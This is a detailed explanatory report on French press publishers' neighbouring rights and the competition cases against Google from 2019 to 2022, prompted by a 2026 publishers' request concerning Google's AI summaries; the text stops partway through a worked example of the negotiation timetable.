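# The French press alliance's August 2026 request against Google's AI summaries and the neighbouring-rights cases behind it

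## The press publishers' right in French law and the powers of the competition authority

On 11 August 2026 the Alliance de la presse d'information générale (APIG, or the Alliance), the association of French daily and general news titles, asked France's competition authority to make Google honour its 2022 commitments on paying for news (Euronews, *Google AI summaries*, 2026). Google had launched AI Overviews in France three weeks earlier, placing AI-written summaries above the ordinary links in search results. Nearly 300 titles joined the request, according to Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026). The request is based on a right that French publishers have held since 2019.

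### The neighbouring right

Copyright belongs to the author of a work, while a neighbouring right belongs to someone who performs it or pays to produce or distribute it. *Rapport d'information sur l'application du droit voisin* (Duby-Muller and Garcia, 2022), the report of a National Assembly inquiry into how the press right was working, traces these rights to the arrival of sound and video recording. The Rome Convention recognised them internationally in 1961, and a French law of 1985 gave them to performers, record and video producers, and broadcasters. Press publishers had no such right and relied on the copyrights that their journalists had assigned to them.

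Copyright worked badly for press publishers against search engines. The senators who proposed the French law in 2018 gave their reasons in a bill reprinted in the Ministère de la Culture's *Droit voisin au profit des agences de presse et des éditeurs* (2019), a collection of the law's preparatory papers. Copyright applies to each work separately, so a publisher who sues has to prove the originality of each text or photograph, and search engines were reproducing millions of them. A neighbouring right would cover a publisher's whole output without requiring that proof.

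According to Duby-Muller and Garcia, the French government dropped an earlier planned bill in 2013, when Google agreed to set up a three-year, €60 million innovation fund and the publishers gave up their demand for a law in return. Germany and Spain passed their own laws, which did not succeed. In March 2016 the European Commission opened a consultation on an EU-wide right.

The result was Article 15 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the copyright directive of 17 April 2019. It gives publishers established in a member state the right to decide whether commercial online services may reproduce their press publications or make them available to the public. The right does not cover private or non-commercial sharing by individuals, hyperlinks, or "individual words or very short extracts". In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide the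 directive's interpretation, the legislators added that the right does not extend to "mere facts" reported in the press, and that the exemption for short extracts should not be read so broadly that the right loses its effect.

France was the first member state to write Article 15 into national law. Law 2019-775 of 24 July 2019 added a chapter to the intellectual property code and applied from 24 October 2019. Its central rule, Article L.218-2, requires an online service to get permission from the publisher or news agency before it reproduces a press publication or communicates it to the public, in whole or in part, in digital form. A "press publication" is a regularly updated collection, under a single title, made up mainly of journalistic writing. It can include photographs and videos, but scientific and academic journals do not count.

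Article L.211-3-1 sets out the exemptions. A publisher cannot forbid hyperlinks or the use of isolated words or very short extracts. The article sets no word limit for extracts, but it goes further than the directive's own article by requiring that the exemption not undermine the publisher's right. The exemption does so in particular when very short extracts replace the publication or spare the reader the need to consult it. A two-line extract that fully answers the reader's question could therefore fall outside the exemption, while a longer string of headlines and links might raise less difficulty. The French article has no counterpart to the directive's recital on mere facts, though a French court would have to read the law in the light of the directive.

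The right lasts two years, counted from 1 January of the year after first publication, so an article published in March 2026 is protected until the end of 2028. The senators had asked for fifty years. The shorter term matters little for news, since most of its value to a search engine lies in its first days.

### What a platform owes

Article L.218-4 deals with money, and most of the later quarrel turns on its three paragraphs.

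Payment is to be calculated on the income from exploitation "of any kind, direct or indirect", or, failing that, as a lump sum. The senators' bill had already explained that an aggregator selling access to links earns directly from press content, while a search engine earns indirectly when news draws an audience and keeps users inside its own services, which raises those services' advertising income. The distinction matters a great deal for Google because a results page with news on it may carry no advertisement and still help bring the user back for a search that does.

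The second paragraph lists what the parties must take into account when they set the amount: the human, material and financial investment of publishers and agencies, the contribution of their publications to political and general information, and the extent to which the online service uses those publications. The list begins with "such as", so other criteria can be added. A national daily with a large newsroom has an argument under the first criterion, and a local weekly may have one under the second, but the article does not rank or weight the criteria or set a percentage.

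Both calculations require figures that only the platform holds. The third paragraph therefore obliges online services to give publishers and agencies all information on how their users use press publications, and all other information needed for a transparent assessment of the payment and how it is shared out. This duty applies even without a contract, so that a publisher can judge an offer before accepting it.

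The article provides no way to break a deadlock between a publisher and a platform. The legislators set no deadline or default rate and created no commission to settle such disputes, relying instead on free negotiation between a newspaper and the company that supplied much of its readership. The next article, L.218-5, does provide a procedure for journalists and other authors, who are entitled to an "appropriate and fair" part of what publishers receive. If publishers and journalists fail to agree on that share within six months, either side can go to a commission chaired by a representative of the state. The commission looks for a compromise and, if it finds none, fixes the share itself within four months.

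### The parties

Three organisations brought the first complaints against Google in November 2019. They were the Alliance, acting with its member unions for the national, regional and departmental dailies and the regional weeklies; the Syndicat des éditeurs de la presse magazine (SEPM), which represents magazine publishers; and Agence France-Presse (AFP). AFP is a news agency that supplies text, photographs and video to other media, so its material often reaches a search engine through its customers' sites.

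A fourth body, the Société des droits voisins de la presse (DVP), came later. It is a collecting society, to which publishers and agencies can hand the management of their rights under Article L.218-3. In January 2022, while the DVP was still being set up, Duby-Muller and Garcia recommended that every publisher and agency join it, arguing that a common negotiator would have more bargaining power with the platforms and would treat small and large titles alike. Membership is voluntary, and the Alliance and AFP had by then chosen to negotiate for themselves.

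### The Autorité and its tools

The Autorité de la concurrence (the Autorité) is an independent administrative authority. A college of seventeen members makes its decisions. The members serve five-year terms and include senior judges, specialists in economics and competition, and people from business, according to the statute reproduced in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2022-1035 QPC* (2023), a file on the Autorité's procedures. A separate investigation service, headed by the rapporteur général, builds the cases.

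The relevant prohibition in the press dispute is on abuse of a dominant position. The French ban is in Article L.420-2 of the commercial code, and its EU equivalent is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A company may lawfully dominate a market, but it may not use that position to impose unfair trading conditions or to discriminate between trading partners without an objective reason. The complainant or the Autorité has to define a market, show that the company dominates it, and show the abuse, a process that usually takes years.

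Interim measures exist because of that delay. *Article L464-1 of the French Commercial code*, as translated by French Business Law, allows the Autorité to act before it has decided the case if the practice causes serious and immediate harm to the economy as a whole, the sector, consumers or the complaining company. The measures can suspend the practice or restore the earlier situation, but they must not exceed what the emergency requires.

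*Mesures Provisoires dans les Enquêtes de Concurrence* (2022), France's paper for the OECD, sets out the conditions that the courts have added to the statute. A company can ask for interim measures only alongside a full complaint. The conduct must be capable of amounting to an infringement, sufficiently convincing evidence must support the claim, and the conduct must be the direct and certain cause of the harm. Between 2017 and May 2022 the Autorité granted two requests and rejected about twenty, most of them for lack of evidence.

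Two of those cases illustrate the threshold. Amadeus, which ran a telephone directory service, won its request against Google after Google suspended some of its advertising accounts. Its calls and turnover had fallen by 90%, and it had no other income to offset the loss. An electricity supplier that accused the incumbent EDF of predatory pricing lost because it was still winning large tenders and could not show that its survival was in doubt. In a third case, on property advertisements, the Autorité refused to act because the harm resulted from the complainant's own choice. This ground is relevant to any dispute where the dominant company can reply that publishers were free to opt out.

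Once the conditions are met, the Autorité has wide latitude over what to order. The Paris Court of Appeal has held that suspending a practice and restoring the earlier situation are only examples of the measures available, so the Autorité can also order a company to do something new, such as open negotiations. The company has ten days to appeal, and the court has a month to rule. The order normally stays in force in the meantime.

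The Autorité can also close a case without finding an infringement, by accepting commitments that the company offers to address its concerns. Once accepted, the commitments are binding. In its 2010 *Alrosa* judgment, on the European Commission's equivalent procedure, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that their concessions may go beyond what the regulator could have imposed, and in exchange avoid a finding of infringement and a possible fine. The exchange is less clearly good for complainants, who get enforceable rules sooner but lose a ruling on whether the conduct was illegal.

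The Autorité can amend, supplement or end commitments on its own initiative or at the request of the original complainant, the economy minister or any company with an interest in the matter. French Business Law's *Article L464-2 of the French Commercial code* gives two grounds for doing so: a material change in one of the facts behind the decision, or incomplete, inaccurate or misleading information from the parties.

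How the Autorité interprets a commitment matters as much as its power to revise one, especially when a company launches a product that nobody had in mind at the time of signing. According to the OECD paper, the Autorité interprets commitments and injunctions strictly, which favours the company. But it also reads them in light of the reasons for the original decision, and considers whether the company has circumvented the obligation in a way that brings back the harm it was meant to prevent. Google can invoke the first of these principles, and the publishers can invoke the other two.

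Settlement is a different procedure, which begins after the investigators have sent formal objections. If the company does not contest them, the rapporteur général can propose a minimum and a maximum fine, and the college then sets the amount within that range. The company gives up its defence on the facts in return for a predictable penalty. It may also promise to change its conduct, which can lower the proposed range.

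The maximum fine for abuse of dominance is 10% of the group's worldwide turnover, based on its highest annual turnover since the year before the practice began. French Business Law's *Article L464-3 of the French Commercial code* applies the same ceiling to a company that breaches interim measures, injunctions or its own commitments. A company that avoided a fine by making commitments can therefore be fined up to the same maximum for breaking them, and the Autorité has to prove only the breach, not dominance or abuse again. When setting the fine, it considers the seriousness and duration of the infringement, the company's situation and any repeat infringements.

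The Autorité can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. For a group with sales of €100 billion a year, considerably less than those of Google's parent company, the maximum fine would be €10 billion and the maximum daily penalty about €13.7 million.

### Why a copyright dispute went to a competition authority

Article L.218-2 requires permission, and publishers can sue a service for infringement if it copies their work without it. But the 2019 law does not prevent publishers from granting free licences, and most did so when Google made this the condition for displaying extracts and photographs. A court hearing an infringement claim would therefore have found a signed authorisation. *Press Publishers' Right* (Spitz, 2020), a French lawyer's commentary, calls Google's strategy very effective as a matter of copyright law.

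Competition law allowed the publishers to raise the question of why they had signed. As Spitz points out, a company can comply with copyright law and still use its size unfairly. The Autorité de la concurrence took the view in its *Decision 20-MC-01 of April 09, 2020 on requests for interim measures* (2020) that the traffic Google sent to news sites was irreplaceable for publishers, who could not risk losing any of their online readership. Their legal right to refuse was therefore almost useless in practice.

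Turning to the Autorité also had practical advantages. It could act within months, demand documents that a newspaper would struggle to obtain, and threaten a penalty large enough to matter to a group of Google's size. Duby-Muller and Garcia concluded that its decisions had moved matters forward where the law's own means of enforcement were too weak. The two deputies had themselves struggled to get information during their inquiry. They offered the platforms closed hearings to explain how they calculated their offers, and both deputies were disappointed with the outcome.

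Enforcing the press publishers' right through competition law has drawbacks. It works best against a dominant company, so a platform with a smaller market share can owe the same payment under Article L.218-4 but face much less pressure to make it. The Autorité's powers also don't make it the natural body to set a price for news. It can order a company to negotiate in good faith and punish it for not doing so, but the two sides still have to agree on the price.

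Duby-Muller and Garcia wrote that the contractual freedom in the law seemed to have reached its limits, and they recommended arbitration by an independent public authority, which Italy and Australia had both adopted in 2021. Deputies in the Assemblée nationale returned to the problem in 2025 with a bill to amend Article L.218-4. One version would have stopped platforms from restricting the display of press content during negotiations and had the government set by decree the list of data platforms must supply. An amendment tabled in the culture committee would have had the media regulator, Arcom, define the criteria for payment and let either side contest the amount before the Paris commercial court.

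## 2019 to 2021: Google's refusal to pay, the order to negotiate and the €500 million fine

### Google's new display policy

On 25 September 2019, a month before the French law took effect, Google announced that it would stop showing previews of European press publications in France unless the publisher asked for them. Search results would still show headlines and links, but no text extracts, photographs or videos. Google said the same day that it would not pay publishers who kept their previews. In a Q&A page for publishers, it explained that search results should depend on relevance and quality, not on commercial deals. The Autorité de la concurrence's interim ruling, *Décision n° 20-MC-01 du 9 avril 2020* (2020), describes the policy in detail.

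Publishers consented by switching on three new tags, which gave Google a free licence. The tags were short pieces of code in a web page that Google's crawlers read. One limited the length of text extracts, another the size of photographs, and the third the length of video previews. Setting the text tag to 0 blocked extracts, and setting it to -1 removed the length limit.

Publishers had no tag to control the display of headlines, which Google kept showing without asking because it considered them exempt as very short extracts. The culture ministry was less sure, and told the investigators that the exemption might depend on how many words a headline contained. AFP had no tags of its own to set, so it depended on its customers' decisions.

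Most publishers accepted within weeks. By 24 October, 28 of the 30 most visited French news sites had installed the tags. In December the Alliance found that 123 of 199 sites had done so. Most of the others belonged to regional weeklies that were still moving online or mainly offered PDF copies of the printed paper.

Most publishers who accepted granted broad licences. According to a study by the agency Mind Media, 86.6% of them set no limit on text, 87.1% allowed photographs at full quality and 78.7% allowed video previews of any length. The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 08 octobre 2020* (2020) gives 87% as the share of publishers who accepted, but that figure seems to come from the same study, where it describes how broad the licences were.

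The culture ministry estimated that Google had cut extracts at around 300 characters before the law. Google now had free permission to copy the full text of most news sites' articles into its results. It replied that publishers who set no limit were trusting it to choose the length most likely to attract clicks, and that it did not use the tag as a substitute for a content licence. Publishers wrote to Google that they were not giving up their claim to payment, but no negotiations followed.

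### Why publishers accepted

The culture ministry described the publishers' position as a prisoner's dilemma. A newspaper that refused while its rivals accepted would appear as a bare link among illustrated results and lose readers to those rivals, while one that accepted when its rivals refused would gain readers. Each publisher therefore did better by accepting, whatever the others did, and none of them was paid.

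A joint refusal would also have hurt publishers. After Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014, visits to Spanish news sites fell by 5.3% to 14%, according to the studies Google submitted.

Losing the preview could reduce a page's traffic both directly and by lowering its search ranking. Google told publishers that previews encourage people to click, and it told the investigators that a page with fewer clicks could fall in the ranking. Google's data showed that users clicked on the first result 20% to 30% of the time, but on the second or third only 5% to 10%.

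Several publishers temporarily went without previews and reported large falls in search traffic. *La Voix du Nord* lost about a third of its traffic from Google between 24 and 27 October 2019. The group that publishes *La Dépêche* reported that visits from search engines fell by more than half on 24 October. News Corp could risk going without previews because France is a small market for it. It measured a 43% fall in clicks for *The Sun*, though page views fell by only 8%.

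These figures come from companies with an interest in the outcome, and some cover only a few days. In Google's own experiment, extracts raised its traffic to news sites by about 7%. In Germany, a group of publishers that refused extracts lost 8% of its daily visits, and the readers went to competitors. The French figure measures traffic from Google and the German one measures all visits, so the two are closer than they look. At a site that gets 45% of its visits from Google, losing a third of that traffic means losing about 15% of all visits. The German publishers found the 8% loss too much and granted Google a free licence after two weeks.

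### The complaints and the interim decision

The SEPM complained to the Autorité on 15 November 2019, and the Alliance and AFP followed on 19 November. All three asked for interim measures and accused Google of abusing both its dominant position and the publishers' economic dependence on it, which are separate offences in French law. The Autorité joined the cases, heard the parties on 5 March 2020 and issued Decision 20-MC-01 on 9 April. It left economic dependence for the main investigation because the evidence of dominance was enough for an urgent ruling.

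Google handled about 90% of searches in France at the end of 2019, and Microsoft's Bing about 5%. The Autorité thought a new competitor would struggle to catch up. Building a search engine takes heavy investment, and a large one has more searches to improve its results and more users to help it target advertising. Google did not dispute that general search was a market, but it denied that its position there had anything to do with the terms it had offered publishers.

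The Autorité answered with traffic figures for 32 press titles. Search engines supplied between 26% and 90% of the titles' redirected traffic, meaning readers who arrived from another site or service. The average was two thirds, nearly all of it from Google. These percentages exclude readers who go directly to a newspaper's site, so Google's share of all visits was lower.

Google's economic study put that share at 31.5%. The study left out searches that included a newspaper's name, and counting them would have raised the figure to almost 37%. Its sample also included foreign newspapers and a website about Algerian visas. The Alliance calculated 45.3% for its own members. By either calculation, a publisher who lost readers from Google had no other source that could replace them, since social networks supplied only 12.6% of visits even in Google's study.

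### The three suspected abuses

The Autorité first considered whether Google had imposed unfair trading conditions. Under European case law, a dominant company may defend its commercial interests, but only within reason. Google had announced a price of zero and ruled out discussion, so there was little doubt that it had imposed its terms. Google argued that the terms were fair because the directive gave publishers a right to forbid the use of their work, not a right to be paid for it. The Autorité agreed that some content might not warrant payment, for example if it had required no particular investment, but did not believe that French legislators had meant all publishers to go unpaid for all their content.

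Google also argued that press content was worth almost nothing to it. It said that news accounted for at most 3% of searches and that advertising on news results brought in very little. This began the dispute over direct and indirect revenues, which continued through every later stage of the case.

The Autorité replied that some advertisements did appear beside news results, so Google had some direct revenue. It gave more weight to indirect revenue. A search that starts with a news story can lead to searches on other subjects, and longer visits give Google more data about its users. Microsoft, which shares Google's interest as a search company, told investigators that displaying press content helped keep users on the search engine and could lead them to a sponsored link.

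Google can also earn money after a reader clicks through to a newspaper's site, because many publishers sell advertising through its systems and it takes a commission. The newspaper may earn something from that visit too, but it earns nothing from readers who find the extract sufficient and stay on Google's page.

Google relied on an internal study, the "Snippet Experiment", to argue that extracts produced no revenue. The study did not specify which revenues it covered, and Google refused to hand over the data or the programs behind it. The Autorité was right to give the study little weight, but its own evidence showed only that indirect revenues existed, not how large they were.

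The second suspected abuse was circumvention of the law. European courts have held that a dominant company can abuse its position by defeating the purpose of a law without breaking it. Google had used the option of a free licence to make non-payment the general rule. The Autorité added that Google might also have broken the law itself by reproducing whole headlines without consent and by withholding information publishers needed to assess a payment.

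The last charge was discrimination, which in European law includes treating different situations in the same way. Google had offered the same zero payment to a national newsroom and to a publisher that invested far less, without applying the criteria in Article L.218-4 to either.

Google justified its refusal to pay by saying that it never paid to index content, because payment would compromise the neutrality of its search engine. AFP produced contracts from 2007 and 2010 under which Google had paid for text extracts and thumbnail images. Google also pointed out that the German competition authority had declined to act against similar conduct in 2015. But that authority had written that a change in the law could alter its assessment, and France now had a different law.

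Interim measures also required serious and immediate harm. The press had lost about €4 billion in annual turnover in ten years, and Google argued that it could not have caused a crisis that had begun long before. It also said that nothing had changed for publishers, since it had never paid them for previews. The Autorité identified a different harm, finding that Google was depriving publishers of a new source of income just as the law created it, and that publishers were now granting Google broader licences than before.

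All these findings were provisional, and the Autorité continued its investigation into whether Google's conduct was in fact an abuse.

### What Google had to do

The Autorité imposed seven orders, which it calls injunctions. Google had to:

1. negotiate payment in good faith with any publisher, news agency or collecting society that asked, using transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and covering all use of protected content since 24 October 2019;
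2. give them the information that Article L.218-4 requires;
3. keep displaying their content during the talks, with the settings they had chosen, and do the same for publishers who had refused a free licence but now wanted to negotiate;
4. conduct the talks within three months of the request;
5. make sure that neither the talks nor their outcome affected how it indexed, ranked or presented protected content;
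6. prevent the talks from affecting its other business with publishers and agencies;
7. send the Autorité a first report within four weeks of the start of talks, and then one on the fifth of every month.

The orders covered every Google service that reproduced protected content, not only the search engine, and were to last until the Autorité ruled on the main complaint. The first injunction also required the talks to produce an offer. The sixth was meant to stop Google from using its advertising services to recover what it paid for press content, or using the talks to push publishers into buying other products.

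The complainants had proposed deadlines ranging from just over a month for the SEPM to six months for AFP. Two of them had also asked for an independent trustee to supervise the talks, but the Autorité chose to rely on Google's monthly reports. It kept the option of bringing in technical experts.

### Was the Autorité setting the terms?

Google objected that the publishers were trying to turn a right to forbid copying into a power to force a purchase. It said it had no demand for paid extracts, and that an obligation to buy them would go against intellectual property law and free-market principles. In Google's view, the complainants wanted it both to distribute their extracts for free and to pay them.

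The Autorité denied creating any obligation to buy. Google had shown press extracts since it launched its search engine in 1998 and had used its new policy to obtain permission to show more of them, so the Autorité found it hard to believe that Google did not want them. The injunctions concerned only the sharing of revenue from content that Google already used. Google could still offer nothing where the law's criteria justified it, and publishers could still grant free licences.

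This is a good answer on price, since the Autorité left the amount to the parties, but a weaker one on the other terms. A buyer can normally refuse a price by walking away, but the third injunction obliged Google to keep displaying the content during the talks, and the fifth prevented a failed negotiation from affecting how it was presented. The Autorité restricted Google's freedom to withdraw previews because the threat of withdrawal had produced the free licences. That is a reasonable justification for an emergency order, but it meant competition law was influencing the terms of the bargain as well as policing it.

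### The appeal

Google appealed in July 2020. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris, Google argued that the French law conflicted with the directive and that France should have notified the European Commission of the law in advance. It also disputed the finding of a probable abuse, the urgency of the case and the proportionality of the injunctions.

The court upheld the decision, which Spitz called the order for Google to negotiate with the publishers, on 8 October 2020. Google did not take the case to France's highest civil court, so the ruling became final.

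The judges' one addition, in the fifth injunction, allowed Google to keep improving its services and to introduce new ones, as long as the changes did not directly or indirectly harm the interests of the rights holders in the negotiations. Without it, Google could have complained that the injunction froze its results pages for as long as the case lasted. Google had just launched a new product, and the addition gave the Autorité a test for that product and any others launched during the talks.

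### Showcase

The day before the ruling, Google announced that it accepted the principle of paying for neighbouring rights. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Google was discussing an agreement with the Alliance based on audience, non-discrimination and contribution to political and general news. The offer covered neighbouring rights together with participation in News Showcase, Google's new news product.

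Showcase was part of a wider partnership called Publisher Curated News. Besides permitting Google to display extracts, publishers had to have their staff select articles for the service and let Google's users read long extracts or even whole articles. Google offered a single payment for all of this, with no separate amount for the extracts and photographs it was already using.

The complainants had already gone back to the Autorité in late August and early September 2020 to report that Google was not following the injunctions. After studying emails and minutes of the negotiations, the Autorité agreed with the complainants in Decision 21-D-17 of 12 July 2021. The Autorité de la concurrence's statement on the ruling, *Remuneration of related rights for press publishers and agencies*, lists breaches of the first, second, fifth and sixth injunctions.

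The most serious breach concerned the duty to negotiate in good faith. Publishers repeatedly asked to discuss payment for existing uses, but Google kept returning to Showcase. Google was free to propose a new partnership, but it also had to let publishers negotiate their neighbouring rights separately. With a single payment for both, a newspaper could not tell whether Google was paying for the existing uses at all.

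Google had also offered nothing for neighbouring rights to titles without "political and general information" status, an official French classification for publications that cover general news and politics. This turned one of the criteria in Article L.218-4 for setting the amount of payment into a condition for receiving any payment, a reading that the Autorité considered to be in bad faith. Google estimated that it earned more direct revenue from the excluded titles than from those with the status, so the exclusion removed more than half of that revenue from the negotiation.

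Google also told AFP and the French federation of press agencies that agencies could not claim payment for material in other companies' publications, so an AFP photograph in a newspaper article would earn AFP nothing from Google. The Autorité replied that the law expressly gives agencies the right, because the legislators wanted to reward whoever had invested in the content.

### Which revenues to count

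For the publishers it was still willing to pay, Google defined revenue narrowly, counting only advertising on search pages that displayed press content. It left out revenue from Google News and Discover (a feed of articles based on a user's past activity), as well as all indirect revenue from the search engine.

The method excluded most of what the Autorité had described in 2020. If someone opened Google to read about an election, saw no advertisements, and then searched for a hotel and clicked on a sponsored link, Google's calculation would include no revenue from the news search, even though the news had brought the user to Google. In its summary of the 2021 decision, the Autorité calls Google's reading of the law excessively restrictive.

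Google's position had some basis, because advertising on a particular page is easy to measure, while nobody can directly observe how many hotel searches people make on Google because it also offers news. But the law expressly includes indirect revenue and allows a lump sum as a fallback, so the difficulty of measuring that revenue could justify estimating it but not excluding it.

Publishers could not make the estimate themselves. The information Google gave them mostly covered search advertising, and its figures for Google News and Discover arrived only days before the end of the negotiating period. The magazine *L'Express* told the investigators that Google had provided no formula or data to support its offer, and had said only that it had an overall budget for French publishers. *Libération*'s proposed contract stated that the overall licence included its neighbouring rights, but the newspaper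 did not know what value Google had placed on them.

### Pressure through other services

Showcase also gave participating publishers more visibility on Google's services. A publisher who insisted on negotiating only neighbouring rights risked being less visible than competitors who had joined. The Autorité found that Google had broken the fifth injunction by tying Showcase access to its overall payment. Publishers had faced similar pressure in 2019, when refusing Google's terms meant losing the preview.

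The sixth injunction was meant to keep other business out of the talks. Google had brought Showcase into them, and in some cases had linked participation to Subscribe with Google, a service that lets readers buy newspaper subscriptions with their Google accounts and gives Google a percentage of the payments. Talks about what Google owed publishers had thus become a way for Google to obtain new content and a share of their subscription income.

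### The January 2021 agreement

In January 2021, while the Autorité was still investigating, the Alliance, the main association of French newspapers, signed a framework agreement with Google on neighbouring rights. Google could now argue that the negotiations had worked.

The Autorité de la concurrence did not accept this. The parties had signed after the three-month deadline, and a signature could not prove that the talks had met the conditions in the injunctions. Publishers had also negotiated from a weak position and with much less information than Google. This reasoning is persuasive because in 2019 nearly all the large publishers had agreed to terms they openly opposed.

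The Alliance's agreement with Google remained in force after the fine. The Autorité said that its decision did not cancel existing contracts, but that publishers could rely on it when asking to change or end them.

### The fine and the daily penalty

The Autorité fined Google €500 million for breaches it called exceptionally serious. It described a "deliberate, elaborate and systematic strategy" of not complying with the first injunction. In its view, Google had first opposed the creation of the right, then tried to limit its practical effect, and finally used Showcase to avoid a separate payment. Atalayar's *France fines Google 500 million for copyright infringements* reported that the Autorité had never imposed a higher fine for disobeying one of its orders.

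The fine was modest for Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, had a turnover of €144.58 billion in 2019, so the fine equalled about thirty hours of sales. The legal maximum, 10% of worldwide turnover, would have been at least €14.5 billion.

The Autorité also ordered Google to make the complainants a new offer for current uses if they asked for one. Google had to include an estimate of all the revenue it earned in France from displaying protected content, and show how much of it came from the publisher or agency concerned. The 2020 decision had ordered Google to provide the information required by law, but had not specified this calculation. The new order still set no percentage for the publisher's share.

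The penalty for missing the deadline was €300,000 a day for each negotiation, starting two months after the complainant's formal request to reopen talks. News reports at the time, including NDTV's, gave the penalty as up to €900,000 a day, which was the maximum for all three complainants together. Even that maximum was far below the legal ceiling of 5% of average daily turnover, which was nearly €20 million a day on Alphabet's 2019 figures.

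Google appealed against the fine and later withdrew its appeal. The injunctions of April 2020 remained in force, and any publisher or agency could return to the Autorité if Google broke them again before the main case ended.

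## 2022: Google's binding commitments on negotiation and payment

The €500 million fine was for disobeying emergency orders and did not settle whether Google's conduct in 2019 had been illegal. The Autorité's investigators kept examining that question and sent Google a preliminary assessment on 3 December 2021. They had the same three concerns the Autorité had raised in 2020: unfair terms, the same zero payment for every publisher, and the use of free licences to get round the 2019 law. Six days later, Google offered commitments. The Autorité accepted a much altered version in Decision 22-D-13 of 21 June 2022 and closed the case without ruling on any of the three concerns.

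### From the first offer to the final text

In its first proposal, Google (2021) admitted no breach of competition law and did not accept the findings of 2020 and 2021. It offered to keep negotiating in good faith, with a trustee to supervise the talks and arbitrators to set a price if the talks failed. The Autorité put the proposal out for comment (a "market test") from 15 December 2021 to 31 January 2022. News Media Europe (2022), an association of news publishers, complained in response that Google made payment for the neighbouring right depend on joining Showcase, and that specialised publications had great difficulty getting any agreement.

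Google sent a revised text on 11 March 2022, and the Autorité's college opened a hearing on 12 April. The SEPM was the only one of the three original complainants to speak. The college also heard the culture ministry, the collecting society DVP, and associations of online publishers and news agencies. It then suspended the hearing, and Google produced new versions on 21, 26, 27 and 29 April and a final one on 9 May. There were ten changes from the first offer to the last, according to France's account in the OECD's *Coopération lors de la conception de mesures correctives en matière de concurrence* (2025).

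The Autorité de la concurrence's press conference slides, *Google accepte un cadre de négociation avec les éditeurs et agences* (2022), compare the two versions on several points. The table adds others from the documents themselves.

| Subject | First offer, 9 December 2021 | Final text, 9 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers covered | Only those with an officially recognised online press service | All publishers that hold the neighbouring right |
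| Agency material on other sites | No specific promise | Google recognises the agency's right if the site reproduces the material unchanged |
| Existing contracts | Outside the commitments | Publishers can reopen them at no cost |
| Showcase and new services | Publishers could insist on leaving them out | Left out unless the publisher asks to include them |
| Basic data | Within 21 working days | Within 10 working days, or 15 for collective talks |
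| Arbitration | Google could decline a licence at the price set | The result binds Google |
| Trustee's experts | Google proposed the names | The trustee chooses them |

The change to arbitration mattered most. Under the December version, the arbitrators would have set a price, but Google would not have had to take a licence at that price. It would only have been a minimum for any offer Google then chose to make, so a publisher could have won its case and still had no contract.

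### The seven commitments

The Autorité de la concurrence (2025) numbers the commitments in the English text of a later decision on Google's compliance. Under the first, Google must negotiate in good faith with any publisher, agency or representative body that asks about payment for showing protected content on Google's products and services, using transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Google must make an offer, which can be zero, and update the amount at least once a year, by 1 February.

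The second commitment covers the data that Article L.218-4 entitles publishers to receive. Google must send a fixed list of figures at the start and answer further questions afterwards. The third requires Google to keep displaying a publisher's content in the same way, with the publisher's chosen settings, until the talks or any arbitration have ended. The fourth allows three months for the talks and provides for arbitration if they fail.

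Under the fifth commitment, neither the talks nor their outcome may affect how Google indexes, ranks or displays protected content. This repeats a 2020 injunction, with a small change in wording. The Paris Court of Appeal had allowed Google to improve its services as long as the changes did not harm rights holders' interests in the negotiations. The commitment adds that the harm must arise "because of or in connection with those negotiations". A newspaper whose articles fell in the search results while it was negotiating payment would have a good case. But if a redesign reduced readership at every news site, including those that were not negotiating, Google could answer that the loss was unconnected to the talks.

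Google had put those extra words in its first offer, and they remained through every later round. Publishers could reply that Google also undertook to comply with the 2020 order and the appeal ruling, where the condition is broader. But the Autorité had issued the 2020 order only for the period until the main case ended, which weakens that reply.

The sixth commitment requires Google to negotiate payment for existing uses independently of any other commercial agreement with the press, whether or not the other party to that agreement is in talks. In December, Google had offered this protection only to publishers that were negotiating at the time.

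The seventh commitment deals with contracts that publishers signed before the decision, when they had less information and no trustee. These publishers can make a new request under the commitments and then amend or end the old contract without penalty. Payments under the old contract continue in the meantime. Publishers that had received an offer but not signed it have the same right, as do those entitled to an offer through an association's framework agreement. The Alliance's members belong to this last group.

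Most of these commitments resemble the seven orders of April 2020. The main additions are the deadlines for data, the trustee, the right to reopen contracts and the arbitration, which the 2019 law does not provide for.

### What content, and on which services

The Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 24-D-03 du 15 mars 2024* (2024) quotes the definition of protected content, which for a publisher covers the "texts, photos and videos" in its press publications. For a news agency, it covers material that publishers reproduce unchanged and anything the agency itself makes available to the general public. AFP can therefore claim payment for its photograph in a regional newspaper, a right Google disputed in 2020, but a dispatch that the newspaper has rewritten falls outside the agency's part of the definition.

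The law's exemptions for hyperlinks and very short extracts apply to both halves of the definition. The definition therefore did not settle the old argument about headlines, which arose again in the next case.

The commitments refer to Google's "products and services" in general, but they separate existing uses from new ones. The Autorité de la concurrence's press release, *Droits voisins* (2022), describes two distinct negotiations, one on existing uses and the other on "Showcase or any other new Google service". The compliance decision defines a new service as one that had not yet been launched when the publisher completed its request. New services are included in the negotiations only if the publisher wants them to be. Even then, Google must negotiate existing uses independently and attach a separate amount to them.

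The clause was a response to Google's 2020 offer of a single payment for both Showcase and existing uses. Each publisher now decides whether to discuss Showcase, and can see what it would be paid without Showcase.

Each publisher's cut-off date also depends on when that publisher sends its request. For example, a service launched in January counts as new for a newspaper that applied the previous autumn, but as existing for one that applies in March.

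### One negotiation from request to award

Suppose a regional newspaper writes to Google on Monday 5 September 2022. It fills in an online form, lists the websites concerned and signs a confidentiality agreement. Google's *Annexe 2* (2026), the current list of what a publisher has to send, also includes whether the publisher has authorised an association or collecting society to negotiate on its behalf. The deadlines start only when the request is complete, so a missing document delays every later step.

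Google then has 10 working days, until 19 September, to send the basic data. If an association were negotiating for a group of newspapers, the limit would be 15 working days, until 26 September. If the newspaper finds the figures on indirect revenue insufficient and asks for more on 26 September, Google has another 15 working days, until 17 October. If Google objects that the request is irrelevant or technically impossible, the trustee gives an opinion, and the 15 working days start from that opinion instead.

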